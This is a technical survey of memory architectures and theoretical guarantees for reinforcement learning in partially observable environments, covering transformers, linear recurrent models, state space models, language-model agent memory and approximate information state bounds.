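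They tested the design on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, where a random policy scores 0 and a human 100:

| Memory | Mean score | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, three layers | 99.3 | 9.25 |
| Transformer-XL, unmodified | 5.0 | 28.6 |
| Normalisation moved, no gates | 107.0 | 28.6 |
| GTrXL, small version | 111.5 | 22.4 |
| GTrXL | 117.6 | 66.4 |

Moving the normalisation accounts for most of the transformer's improvement. The LSTM is less than half the size of even the small GTrXL, so we can't tell from the table how much of GTrXL's lead comes from attention and how much from size. That lead was largest on the levels that need memory. GTrXL also did much better than the LSTM in a task where a robot has to discover and then repeat a hidden sequence of number pads, even when the LSTM trained for twice as long. The gates mainly made training more stable.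 Across 25 training configurations in a maze task, 16% of runs diverged without the gates and none diverged with them.

Later work shows that such gates aren't always necessary. The transformer agents in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* use the layout of the language model GPT-2, which already puts the normalisation in the better place. A single layer was enough for their longest memory task.

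### Remembering and assigning credit

That paper examines whether transformers help because they remember better or because they are better at identifying which action earned a reward. It defines a length for each ability. The *memory length* of a task is the number of recent steps needed to predict the next reward and observation as accurately as with the full history. Some optimal policy never needs to look back further than that. The *credit assignment length* is the number of steps it takes for the best action to earn strictly more reward than its alternatives.

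Two versions of the T-maze separate memory length from credit assignment length. In the passive version, the agent sees the sign at the start and receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule in the corridor. The memory length is the whole episode, but the credit assignment length is one step. Transformer agents solved this maze at every length tested, up to 1,500 steps. LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where they scored less than the 0.5 that a memoryless agent gets by guessing.

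In the active version, the sign is one step to the left of the start, so the agent must first go and read it. At 250 steps, both kinds of agent failed. The transformer agent reached the junction and evidently had enough memory for this maze. But the step to the left carries no penalty and raises the reward only at the very end, and only if the agent uses the sign. As long as the agent guesses at the junction, stepping left and stepping right both have an expected return of 0.5. This is the same deadlock as between storing the sign and responding to it in a recurrent network. Transformers did help at lengths of around 100, and extra layers also helped up to that length.

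The 1,500-step result also comes from a maze with very simple inputs. In a comparable task with images, where the agent has to recall one of three colours, transformers did only slightly better than LSTMs at long delays, and both were close to the one-in-three success rate of guessing. In simulated robot tasks with hidden velocities or positions, which need only a few steps of memory, transformers mostly learned more slowly than LSTMs.

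### Where attention struggles

In a variant of the two-state example, the agent starts in 1a, action A leaves the hidden state unchanged, and action B swaps it. The agent is in 1a exactly when it has played B an even number of times. A recurrent memory needs one bit, which it flips after every B. A transformer doesn't carry a bit from step to step, so it has to work out the state from the whole list of past actions.

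Computer scientists call this problem PARITY. It is a *regular language*, a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise while reading one symbol at a time. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* that every regular language can be turned into a POMDP. The agent observes the symbols one by one and earns a reward at the end for correctly accepting or rejecting the string. Any method that solves all POMDPs must therefore recognise all regular languages.

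Lu and colleagues then apply a known limit on attention. If the history has $n$ entries and one of the earlier ones changes, the output of a given transformer changes by at most a constant divided by $n$. For PARITY, changing a single entry always reverses the right answer. If the layers that turn the output into values or action probabilities respond smoothly, then beyond some history length the agent can't be right about both the original history and the changed one. The proof doesn't cover an agent that takes the action with the highest value, because a tiny difference in values can decide its choice. They acknowledge that a hand-built transformer can recognise PARITY in this way.

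A second theorem covers agents whose strings have a maximum length. Assuming the circuit classes TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle the hardest regular languages at every length unless its width grows faster than any polynomial or its numerical precision keeps increasing. Lu and colleagues know of no existing POMDP benchmark with discrete states in this hardest group.

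Their experiments compare a transformer with GPT-2's architecture, an LSTM and the *linear recurrent unit* (LRU), a recurrent network that has no tanh in its update. All three learned the language tasks when the strings were short. As the strings grew longer, the LSTM performed best and the transformer worst. On eight robot tasks with hidden velocities or positions, the average scores were 88.2 for the LRU, 74.6 for the LSTM and 39.3 for the transformer. According to the paper's text, both recurrent models beat the transformer on all eight tasks, but in its table the LSTM did so on only five.

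The theorems can't explain the gap on the robot tasks, because two successive positions give a velocity and attention can easily pick out two recent entries. The three models scored about the same with full observations, so partial observability does seem to be what hurts the transformer, but probably by making training harder. The LRU matched the transformer on the passive T-maze and did better on the image task, while the LSTM fell behind on both.

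### Linear recurrence and the scan

Attention itself turns into a recurrence if one changes how it computes the weights. Suppose the weight is a product $f(q_t) \cdot f(k_i)$ instead of an exponential. The query then factors out of the sum over the past, and what remains is a running total:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + f(k_t)\, v_t^\top$$

The agent can store this matrix and discard the history. Lu and colleagues point out that several transformer variants do this, and that they are all restricted forms of one general update:

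$$z_t = A\, z_{t-1} + \varphi(x_t)$$

A memory model of this form is a *linear recurrent model*. Only the dependence on the old memory has to be linear, so the encoder $\varphi$ and the layers that read $z_t$ can be any networks.

Linearity makes it possible to train in parallel over time. Write one step as the map $z \mapsto A_1 z + b_1$ and the next as $z \mapsto A_2 z + b_2$. Together they make

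$$z \mapsto A_2 A_1 z + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

which has the same form, so two steps collapse into one matrix and one vector before anyone knows what $z$ is. Processors can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. This procedure is a *scan*. It covers 1,024 steps in about ten rounds, whereas an ordinary recurrent network needs 1,024 updates in sequence. With a tanh in the update, two steps don't collapse into anything simpler.

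Morad and colleagues compare how the costs grow with a history of $n$ steps, given enough parallel processors:

| Memory | Training time | Training memory | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | $n$ | $n$ | constant |
| Transformer | $\log n$ | $n^2$ | $\log n$ |
| Linear recurrent model | $\log n$ | $n$ | constant |

Multiplying full matrices would still be slow, so most designs make $A$ diagonal. This loses little generality, because almost every matrix becomes diagonal after a change of coordinates if complex numbers are allowed. Each entry of the memory then has its own multiplier $\lambda$, and the magnitude $|\lambda|$ sets how quickly old inputs and gradients fade.

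In the simplest models, $A$ is fixed once training ends. More recent ones, such as Mamba, compute a new $A(x_t)$ from each input. A scan still works, since the matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ above need not be equal. In the tiger problem, each signal the agent hears while listening moves the log-odds by 1.73 in one direction or the other, and a fixed multiplier of 1 can keep the running total. But the total has to return to zero once the agent opens a door. With a fixed multiplier, the model would have to subtract the total itself, which $\varphi$ doesn't take as input. An input-dependent model resets the total by setting the multiplier to 0 for that step.

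The swap variant needs input-dependence for a similar reason. A memory with values +1 and −1 should change sign after each action B and stay the same after each action A. With a fixed $A$, the memory can only add up contributions from past actions, and the layers that read it must compute whether the total is odd or even.

### Fast and Forgetful Memory

Morad and colleagues' own model shows how such a design comes together. Its memory is a table of complex numbers $S_{jk}$. Row $j$ stores one feature $\tilde x_j$ of the input and has a trained decay rate $\alpha_j$, and column $k$ has a trained frequency $\omega_k$:

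$$S_{jk}(t) = e^{-(\alpha_j + i\omega_k)}\, S_{jk}(t-1) + \tilde x_j(t)$$

After $n$ steps, an input has shrunk by a factor $e^{-\alpha_j n}$ and rotated through an angle of $\omega_k n$. The decay gradually erases the input, while the rotation records its age. With a period of 104 steps, an input from 26 steps ago is a quarter turn away from a new one. Decay alone would also distinguish old inputs from new ones, but only by erasing the old ones. An entry that rotates and decays slowly can keep both an input and its age, though the age is known only up to a whole number of turns.

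The age of every stored input increases by one at each step. Since $e^{\xi(n+1)} = e^{\xi} e^{\xi n}$, the exponential form allows a single multiplication to update them all, whereas updating them separately would take longer as inputs accumulate. One gate scales down the parts of each new input that are not worth storing, and another mixes the memory's output with the current input.

On a graphics processor, the model trained nearly 100 times faster than the fastest recurrent network. Its average return across the POPGym benchmark tasks was 0.399. Removing rotation lowered this to 0.382, and removing decay lowered it to 0.333, which is worse than a GRU. In a task where the agent has to repeat what it saw 32 steps earlier, the actor's memory learned decay rates that leave about a tenth of an input after 32 steps, while the critic's memory decayed far more slowly. A designer can read these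 decay rates directly from the trained model, and starting training with suitable rates improved the result.

The speed has a cost in precision. The parallel formula multiplies by $e^{\alpha n}$ as well as $e^{-\alpha n}$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,024 steps the larger factor is about $3 \times 10^{44}$, too large for ordinary single-precision numbers, so the model uses double precision. (A scan over pairs, as described above, avoids the large factor.)

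Morad and colleagues call the model's output a Markov state, but the design doesn't guarantee that it is one. They prove that the memory can approximate any weighted sum of past inputs in which the weight depends only on age. This includes a fixed window and a running count, but not a count that restarts when a door opens.

### State space models and unitary memories

State space models, which come from control theory, use nearly the same update. They convert a continuous-time linear system into steps of length $\Delta$, which gives multipliers of the form $e^{-(\alpha + i\omega)\Delta}$. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapted one of them, S5, to reinforcement learning. Training sequences often run past the end of an episode, and memory must not carry over into the next one, so the adapted scan resets it there. This reset is again an input-dependent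 multiplier of 0.

The length-preserving cells in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* take the opposite approach to forgetting by multiplying the memory by a *unitary* matrix, whose multipliers all have size exactly 1. They are closely related to linear models, but they then apply a nonlinear function, so they can't use a scan. One cell, which computes its rotation from the current observation, had a clear lead in controlling a walking robot that senses only velocities. It made no progress in Craftax, a survival game, which the paper attributes to too little tuning. The other two cells far outscored the GRU in Craftax, but this is weak evidence because the paper could not reproduce the published GRU results for that game.

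### When the log-belief is linear

So one design loses a good deal when it can't forget, and another does well on some tasks with a rotation that forgets nothing. Zhao and colleagues offer a theory that could account for both. Let $w_t(s)$ be the logarithm of the belief in state $s$, without the rescaling that makes beliefs sum to 1. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule becomes

$$w_t(s') = \log \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{w_{t-1}(s)} + \log O(o \mid s',a)$$

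Exponentiating and rescaling recovers the belief, so $w_t$ is an information state.

Suppose that each action only permutes the hidden states: every state moves to one definite successor, and no two share the same one. The sum then has a single term, and the logarithm cancels the exponential. If $P_a$ is the matrix that rearranges the entries,

$$w_t = P_a\, w_{t-1} + \log O(o \mid \cdot\,, a)$$

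This update is exactly linear. It needs one number per hidden state, and the encoder only has to compute the log-probability of the observation given each state. The matrix depends on the action, so the memory has to be input-dependent unless every action has the same effect. The multipliers of a permutation all have size 1, as in the unitary cells.

When actions do not affect the state, Zhao and colleagues extend the result to all deterministic transitions, including those in which several states lead to the same one. With such merging, some states become impossible after a few steps. The encoder has to correct for this early on, using the step count and a short window of observations. They admit that such an encoder is unusual in practice.

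When there are actions, the proof requires each one to permute the states. This excludes the original two-state example, where A sends both states to 1a. A linear memory can still handle that example by multiplying the old memory by 0 and storing the last action. The same kind of reset works for the tiger problem, which the theorem also doesn't cover. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a linear memory to be exact.

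### Noise and the adaptive filter

Random transitions put several terms into the sum, and the logarithm of a sum is not linear. Take two states that normally stay put but swap with probability $\epsilon$. If $z$ is the log-odds of the first state, the prediction step turns it into

$$z' = \log \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,e^{z} + \epsilon}{\epsilon\, e^{z} + 1 - \epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.005$, the exact update changes a value of 1 to 0.988 and a value of 10 to 5.28, whereas a linear update would have to shrink both by the same factor. The exact update barely changes weak beliefs but reduces strong ones to below about 5.29, because the state may have just changed, however good the old evidence was.

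Zhao and colleagues replace this ceiling with steady forgetting. Their *adaptive logit filter* is

$$w_t = (1-\delta)\, P_a\, w_{t-1} + \delta \log O(o \mid \cdot\,)$$

where $P_a$ is the permutation that the transitions nearly follow and $\epsilon$ measures how far they depart from it. The filter's guess is the state with the largest entry. A small $\delta$ averages over many observations and smooths out sensor errors, but it also makes the filter slow to notice an irregular jump, meaning a transition that departs from the permutation.

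The filter effectively looks back about $1/\delta$ steps. If there was no irregular jump in that stretch, the evidence all points the same way, and a long enough average almost always gets the state right. The chance that there was one is of order $\epsilon/\delta$. The long-run error therefore vanishes as $\epsilon$ goes to 0, provided that $\delta$ also goes to 0 but more slowly than $\epsilon$ does. With $\delta = \lambda/\log(1/\epsilon)$ and a small enough constant $\lambda$, the probability of a wrong guess is at most of order

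$$\epsilon \log(1/\epsilon)$$

This expression is 0.046 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 0.0069 for $\epsilon = 0.001$. The best nonlinear filter has an error of the same order, including the logarithm, though perhaps with a smaller constant. Jumps occur at a rate of about $\epsilon$, and after each one the filter has to reverse a belief whose log-odds are near their maximum of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. With a sensor that is right 80% of the time and $\epsilon = 0.005$, reversing the belief takes about four more signals for the new state than for the old one.

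The theorem requires a sensor for which every observation is possible in every state and, when actions matter, no two states produce observations with the same probabilities. The guarantee concerns only which state is most likely. The numbers it covers are not log-beliefs, so an agent that needs to know how certain it is, as in the tiger problem, may not be able to work that out from them.

Zhao and colleagues checked the theory by simulating two states that almost always alternate, with a sensor that is right 90% of the time. For values of $1/\epsilon$ between 30 and 250, the error fell towards zero when $\delta$ followed the theorem's conditions, but not when $\delta$ was 0, 1 or $\epsilon^2$.

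They then built RingWorld, a ring of 12 positions with two goals, three traps and four beacons. The agent moves one or two positions in either direction, and each move has a 5% chance of falling short and a 5% chance of overshooting. The agent observes only which beacon seems strongest. They trained the same policy-gradient algorithm with several kinds of memory. The exact belief, computed from the model, gave the best returns. The exact log-belief $w_t$ contains the same information, but the agent learned slowly and erratically from it because the entries of $w_t$ keep drifting towards minus infinity. An information state can therefore be a poor input for a neural network. With the adaptive filter, whose entries stay bounded, the agent learned quickly and came close to the best result.

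Both of those memories use the true model. Agents that learned a linear memory from scratch did worse. An S5 memory needed 256 units to match a learned adaptive filter with 12 units, and neither performed as well as the filter built from the true model. A good linear memory provably exists in such environments, but the agents didn't quite learn one in this small game.

The filter's multipliers have size $1-\delta$, so in theory the right amount of forgetting depends on the noise in the environment. With the constant from the two-state simulation, $\lambda = 0.7$, the size is 0.77 for $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 0.92 for $\epsilon = 0.0001$. This may be why unitary cells do well on some tasks while Fast and Forgetful Memory does worse without decay, although neither paper measured how noisy its tasks were. At the other extreme, if the two states swap half the time, past observations carry no information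 about the present state, so memory does not help. Zhao and colleagues' results do not settle how well linear memories do between these extremes.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model faces a POMDP. It receives messages, web pages and tool outputs, and has to infer from them what a user wants or whether a service is working. Its immediate memory is the text in its context. When that text grows too long, the software around the model either drops the oldest part, which makes the context a sliding window over the history, or has the model write a summary, which is a recurrent memory update written in text. Many agents also save notes in an external store and retrieve the ones that seem relevant.

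Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, argue that these notes usually record a conclusion without its uncertainty. The same objection applies to a tiger agent that stores only the most probable door. A note can also stop the agent from collecting the observations that would correct it. For example, after a few timeouts, an agent may note that a service has failed, then avoid the service and never see evidence that the fault was temporary.

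Their system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions about each question, each with a score between 0 and 1. When a new observation supports a candidate with strength $\Delta$, as judged by the language model, its score $p$ becomes

$$p' = 1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta)$$

up to a maximum of 0.99. If the observation supports a rival, the score drops to 0.25 and the system archives the old value. The agent sees all the stored candidates and their scores when it retrieves a note.

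This update differs greatly from Bayes' rule. Suppose the tiger agent used the update with a strength of 0.7 for every signal. Three signals from the left would raise the score for "left" to 0.7, 0.91 and then 0.973. One signal from the right would then cut that score to 0.25 and give "right" a score of 0.7, whereas Bayes' rule would still give "left" a probability of 0.97. Liao and colleagues describe the scores as confidence values for ranking, not calibrated probabilities, and the scores for one question need not add up to 1.

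Even so, keeping the alternatives seems to help. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the agent succeeded in 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the next best memory system and 22.4% without memory. Its success rate fell to 28.7% when each note held a single conclusion instead of scored candidates. When Liao and colleagues planted false notes, BeliefMem corrected them nearly twice as often as a memory of single conclusions. The ALFWorld figures overstate how much this kind of memory helps with partial observability, though, because the store also holds lessons from earlier tasks. Part of the gain over an agent without memory comes from knowing how such tasks usually go, which would help even if the agent could see the whole house.

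## What is proved when the summary is approximate or learned

In practice, an agent state is almost never an exact information state. A window drops old observations, and a trained network keeps only what it learned to keep. The possible loss in performance depends on two errors, one in predicting the next reward from the agent state and the other in predicting the next agent state.

### Two errors and what they can cost

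Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, relax the two conditions for an information state. An agent state is an *approximate information state* with errors $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if some fixed functions $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ satisfy, for every history and every action,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t] - \hat r(Z_t, A_t)\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

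$$d\bigl(\Pr(Z_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t),\; \hat P(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t)\bigr) \le \delta$$

Here $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Suppose the agent treats $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ as a true MDP and follows the policy that is optimal there. Let $\hat V$ be the optimal value function of that MDP, and let $\text{span}(\hat V)$ be its largest value minus its smallest. Compared with the best policy that uses the full history, the agent loses at most

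$$\frac{2\bigl(\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\text{span}(\hat V)\bigr)}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof follows one step of the Bellman equation. Let $\alpha$ be the largest gap between the true optimal value of any history and $\hat V$ of its summary. The reward error adds at most $\varepsilon$ to this gap. Moving a share $\delta$ of the probability from the best next agent state to the worst lowers the average value by $\delta\,\text{span}(\hat V)$, so the prediction error adds at most $\gamma\,\delta\,\text{span}(\hat V)$. The gap at the next step adds at most $\gamma\alpha$. Hence $\alpha \le \varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\text{span}(\hat V) + \gamma\alpha$, and solving for $\alpha$ gives half the bound. The same argument, applied to the gap between $\hat V$ and the policy's actual return, gives the other half.

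With $\gamma = 0.9$, both errors at 0.01 and a span of 10, the loss is at most $2(0.01 + 0.09)/0.1 = 2$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 10, so the guarantee is useful but not tight. Nine-tenths of the bound comes from $\delta$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a span of 100, the same errors give a bound of 200 on a loss that can't exceed 100. Both errors must fall to 0.001 to bring the bound back to 20% of the largest possible value.

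In the variant of the two-state example where staying put fails 10% of the time, let the agent state be the last action. Its next value is the action the agent is about to take, so it predicts itself perfectly and $\delta = 0$. After an A, the belief in 1a is between 0.9 and 1, so the expected reward for switching to B is between 0.8 and 1. Setting $\hat r = 0.9$ gives $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a loss of at most 2, out of a possible 20. The actual loss is zero, because the agent alternates. In the original example, the observation X also predicts its own next value perfectly, but its reward error is 1. The bound is then 20, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 20 anyway.

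Seyedsalehi and colleagues let the errors differ from step to step and discount the later ones. In the 20-cell T-maze, an agent state that records only the position has a reward error of 1 at the junction and none elsewhere. The junction is 21 steps from the start, so the bound on the loss from the start is $2 \times 0.9^{21} \approx 0.22$. An agent that always goes up at the junction loses exactly this much after a "down" sign, because it gets a return of −0.11 instead of +0.11. The factor of 2 is therefore sometimes necessary.

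Subramanian and colleagues derived the bound for planning, but Seyedsalehi and colleagues point out that it also covers the limit of Q-learning. For a fixed finite agent state and a fixed behaviour policy, Q-learning converges to the solution of an artificial MDP, whose rewards and transitions serve as $\hat r$ and $\hat P$. The limit still depends on the behaviour policy, but the two errors bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of optimal. For this kind of agent, Morad and colleagues' claim is approximately true, and the bound quantifies the approximation.

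Sometimes a designer can bring both errors to zero without knowing the model. Subramanian and colleagues describe a maintenance problem in which a machine wears out at random, and the operator can keep it running or pay to stop and inspect it, then possibly repair or replace it. The condition in which the operator last left the machine and the time since then together form an exact information state. This is true for any rate of wear and any repair cost, so an ordinary learning algorithm can use the pair without knowing the rate or the cost. The time since the last inspection has no upper limit, but capping it at a large value makes the table finite and adds only a small error.

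Total variation suits agent states with finitely many values but is useless for a recurrent network whose memory is a list of real numbers. If the model predicts a next value of exactly 0.500 and the true one is 0.501, the two distributions don't overlap and $\delta = 1$. Subramanian and colleagues therefore allow other distances. With the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, the error here is 0.001. The steepest slope of $\hat V$ then replaces the span in the bound, so the guarantee is strong only if similar memories have similar values.

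### Training a memory to predict

Both errors concern predictions of things the agent sees, so it can train its memory to reduce them without a model of the hidden states. A simple version of the loss that Subramanian and colleagues propose is

$$\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl[\lambda\,\bigl(R_{t+1} - \hat r(Z_t, A_t)\bigr)^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\bigl\|O_{t+1} - M_t\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

where $M_t$ is the network's prediction of the average next observation and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term uses the next observation instead of the next agent state. This is legitimate because a recurrent memory computes its next value from that observation. It also removes an easy way to cheat, since a memory that stores nothing predicts itself perfectly.

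An information state does not have to predict observations. Suppose a robot's camera picks up a television showing a film that has no effect on the reward. An exact information state can ignore the film, but this loss trains the network to keep track of it.

A low loss doesn't guarantee a small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, because these bound the error over all histories, while the loss is an average over the histories that occur in training. In the T-maze, an agent that has forgotten the sign has a reward error of 1 on one step in 22, so its mean squared error is only 0.045. The second term of the loss also depends only on the average observation. If a sensor reads +1 or −1 with equal probability, a network that always predicts 0 matches the mean but not the distribution. Encoding each discrete observation as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere avoids this problem, because the average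 of such lists gives the probability of every observation. For continuous observations, Subramanian and colleagues recommend the loss only when the next observation is nearly certain.

They trained policy-gradient agents with a prediction loss of this type and compared them with an LSTM agent trained by PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. In the tiger problem and three other small tasks, both kinds of agent came close to the best planning solution. In the fifth task, where a rover with a noisy sensor decides which rocks to sample, the LSTM agent got stuck at a poor policy, but the agents with the prediction loss did not.

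Seyedsalehi and colleagues ran the more controlled comparison. Their agent, RQL-AIS, is the same as a single-machine version of R2D2 except for how its memory learns. In R2D2 the errors in the Q-values train the memory, while in RQL-AIS only the prediction loss does. They tested both on 22 MiniGrid tasks, which are small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of the room and gets a reward only at the end. These are some of the scores, averaged over five runs:

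| Task | RQL-AIS | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Door and key, 6 × 6 grid | 0.920 | 0.968 |
| Door and key, 8 × 8 grid | 0.932 | 0.000 |
| Key corridor, four rooms | 0.778 | 0.000 |
| Key corridor, six rooms | 0.079 | 0.000 |
| Wall crossing, 11 × 11 grid | 0.771 | 0.407 |
| Lava crossing, 11 × 11 grid | 0.267 | 0.494 |

R2D2 scored higher in 13 tasks, mostly by a small margin, and RQL-AIS in eight. But R2D2 scored zero in seven tasks, and RQL-AIS made some progress in six of those, so RQL-AIS has the higher average over all 22 tasks, at 0.75 against 0.59. Seyedsalehi and colleagues connect R2D2's failures with sparse rewards. An agent that never reaches the goal learns nothing from its Q-values, but it can still learn to predict what it will see. The gain may come from having something to learn on every step rather than from a memory that is closer to Markov, and the experiment can't separate these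 two explanations. It also uses the loss outside its safest range, because a separate network first compresses each observation into a continuous vector, and the loss checks only the average of that vector.

### When values are no longer in a table

The convergence theorem for Q-learning on a fixed agent state assumes that the values are stored in a table. A table can't hold a value for every camera image or every state of a network, so most agents use function approximation. In the simplest kind, the value is a weighted sum of fixed features, $V(z) = \theta^\top \varphi(z)$, and the agent learns only the weights $\theta$.

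Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, proves that under a fixed policy the weights of TD(0) converge with probability 1 even when the data are not Markov. The main condition is *ergodicity*, meaning that long-run averages settle and the influence of the past on expected future values fades quickly enough. The features must also be bounded, and none can be redundant.

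An artificial MDP built from long-run averages again defines the limit. The limit is the function that stays the same when one applies that MDP's Bellman equation and then replaces the result with the closest function the features can express, measured by mean squared error weighted by how often each state occurs. Its error relative to the artificial MDP's value function is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error the features permit, or ten times at $\gamma = 0.9$. That value function may differ from the policy's real value. Kara uses filter stability to bound this difference for windows in a POMDP, but the paper doesn't bound it for non-Markov processes in general.

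The theorem does not depend on where the process comes from, so it should also cover a linear value layer on top of a frozen recurrent network, if the network's memory meets the conditions.

Q-learning with linear features has no such guarantee. Its Bellman update takes a maximum over actions, so it always shrinks the largest error but not always the weighted mean squared error. The result is then replaced with the closest function the features can represent. This step can't increase the weighted mean squared error, but it can increase the largest error, so neither error is guaranteed to shrink over the two steps together.

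The failure can occur even in a fully visible MDP. Suppose the MDP has two states and no rewards, so every correct Q-value is 0. In state 1 the only action leads to state 2, and in state 2 the agent can stay or go back. A single weight $w$ sets the estimates to $w$ in state 1, $2w$ for staying in state 2 and 0 for going back. Suppose $w$ starts at 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. In state 1 the target is $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$, so an update raises $w$ by $0.8\,\alpha w$. After a stay in state 2 the target is also $1.8w$, which is below the estimate of $2w$, so the update lowers $w$ by $0.4\,\alpha w$. If the agent stays half the time, it visits state 1 once for every stay, and $w$ grows without limit.

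Q-learning with general linear features has no convergence guarantee even in an MDP. Even a perfect memory, which would turn a POMDP into an MDP, would therefore not provide one.

Kara lists three exceptions. In the first, the features represent the rewards and transitions of the artificial MDP exactly. In the second, the agent explores in nearly the same way as its greedy policy would act. In the example, Kara's condition holds if the agent stays at least about 80% of the time, though $w$ shrinks to 0 whenever the agent stays more than two-thirds of the time. In the third, each feature is 1 inside one cell of a grid and 0 outside it, which amounts to a table over the cells. DRQN and R2D2 fit none of these, since they learn their features and explore with policies that nobody has shown to be close enough to the greedy one for Kara's condition.

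### Neural actors and critics

An actor-critic evaluates its current policy and then improves it, so its critic doesn't need the maximum over actions that causes the trouble in Q-learning. The guarantees for neural networks are for actor-critic methods.

*Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2024) analyses an actor-critic with a recurrent actor and a recurrent critic. The natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities rather than the weights. The paper bounds the error after a finite number of updates, for networks so wide that their weights barely move from their random starting values. The bounds are favourable when the task needs only a short memory and get much worse with long dependencies. As Huang and colleagues point out, the analysis also assumes that the training samples are independent. With $\gamma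 = 0.9$, an agent could get one such sample by starting a new run, stopping with probability 0.1 at each step and keeping only the last step, which would take about ten steps per sample. Agents normally train on all the steps of a run, and neighbouring steps are strongly correlated.

Huang and colleagues remove the independence assumption but use windows instead of a recurrent network. Their critic is a neural network that takes the window as input and is trained by a form of TD learning on a single run while the policy stays fixed. Then, for every window, the agent multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\kappa \hat Q}$, where $\hat Q$ is the critic's estimate and $\kappa$ a step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Under the theorem, an agent with a budget of a million steps goes through 100 policies and evaluates each for 10,000 steps.

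The measure of performance is *regret*, the total over all steps of the gap between the best possible value and the value of the policy in use. The policy's value here is its value in the window MDP, which filter stability keeps close to the real one. After $N$ steps, the regret is at most of order $N^{5/6}$, ignoring logarithms. The bound on average regret per step therefore falls as $N^{-1/6}$, and halving it takes 64 times as many steps.

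The rate holds only if the window and the network grow with $N$. For a million steps and a filter that forgets half of its starting point at each step, the window must cover about seven steps. The network's width must be at least of order $N^2$, which is about a trillion units per layer for a million steps. If the window and the network stay fixed in size, the bound eventually grows in proportion to $N$.

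Three other conditions limit what the theorem covers. Filter stability must hold for every pair of histories that share a window, which rules out the tiger problem and the T-maze. The data from each intermediate policy must cover the windows and actions that the best policy uses. The environment restarts with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ an agent in a 20-cell T-maze would reach the junction in 11% of runs.

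In experiments on an 11-state maze, the method was more stable than Q-learning and converged sooner than a standard actor-critic. Lengthening the window from two steps to four barely helped. With a maze this small, the experiments check the implementation more than they test the theory, and no experiment could meet the theory's conditions on width.

Few agents in use satisfy the conditions of either theorem. PPO's policy update belongs to the same broad family as that of Huang and colleagues' method, but PPO normally trains a single actor network for all inputs, with a few hundred units per layer, and doesn't require the data to cover what the best policy would do. The recurrent versions of SAC and TD3 learn from replayed data, which neither analysis considers. Huang and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

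### A memory that changes while the agent learns

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the update function $\phi$ never changes. When an agent trains its memory and its policy together, $\phi$ changes with every batch of data, and so does the meaning of each agent state.

This can make Q-learning fail even if the memory is Markov at every moment. In the original two-state example, suppose the memory is one bit that records the last action, with A stored as 0 and B as 1. Q-learning learns a value of 10 for switching actions and 8 for repeating the last one. If training then reverses the code, so that A is stored as 1 and B as 0, the memory still identifies the last action and is still an information state, but the action with the higher value in the table is now always the one the agent just took. The agent earns −1 per step until it relearns the values.

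If the code reversed every thousand steps while the agent explored at random, each entry would receive rewards of +1 and −1 equally often. With step sizes that average over all visits, every value would approach 0, which is also what an agent with no memory learns from random exploration.

Real networks don't usually swap their codes so neatly, but smaller changes to the codes have a milder version of the same effect. In the proof for a fixed agent state, the estimates move towards the values of one artificial MDP. If $\phi$ changes, the artificial MDP changes too, and so do the values that the estimates are moving towards.

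In Cayci and Eryilmaz's analysis, wide networks avoid the difficulty because the memory's weights barely move, so what it represents barely changes. Subramanian and colleagues avoid it by having the parts of the agent learn at different speeds. Their memory learns from the prediction loss with step sizes $a_k$, and their policy learns by policy gradient with step sizes $b_k$ that shrink faster, so that $b_k/a_k$ goes to 0. For example, with $a_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $b_k = k^{-0.9}$, the policy's step size after a million updates is 1.6% of the memory's. The policy changes so slowly relative to the memory that the analysis of its updates can treat the memory as already settled. In the actor-critic version, the critic learns more slowly than the memory but faster than the policy.

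Under standard technical conditions, this procedure converges to a stationary point, and the bound on lost value then applies with whatever $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ the memory has reached. This result comes closest of those here to what Morad and colleagues claim, because it covers a memory learned along with the policy. But a stationary point is only a point where the gradients vanish, and the T-maze deadlock, in which the memory stores nothing about the sign and the policy does not use the memory, is also one. The reward error at the junction is then 1, so the bound correctly allows for losing all the value that knowing the sign would provide.

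Some designers reverse the separation of speeds by giving the recurrent part a small learning rate, so that the values adapt to a memory that hardly changes. But many agents train everything at similar and roughly constant rates, so neither argument applies to them.

In 2023, it was still an open question whether Q-learning converges when the memory and the Q-function are learned in parallel. Seyedsalehi and colleagues left a proof to future work that year. Their theorem doesn't cover their own agent, RQL-AIS, because it learns both in parallel.

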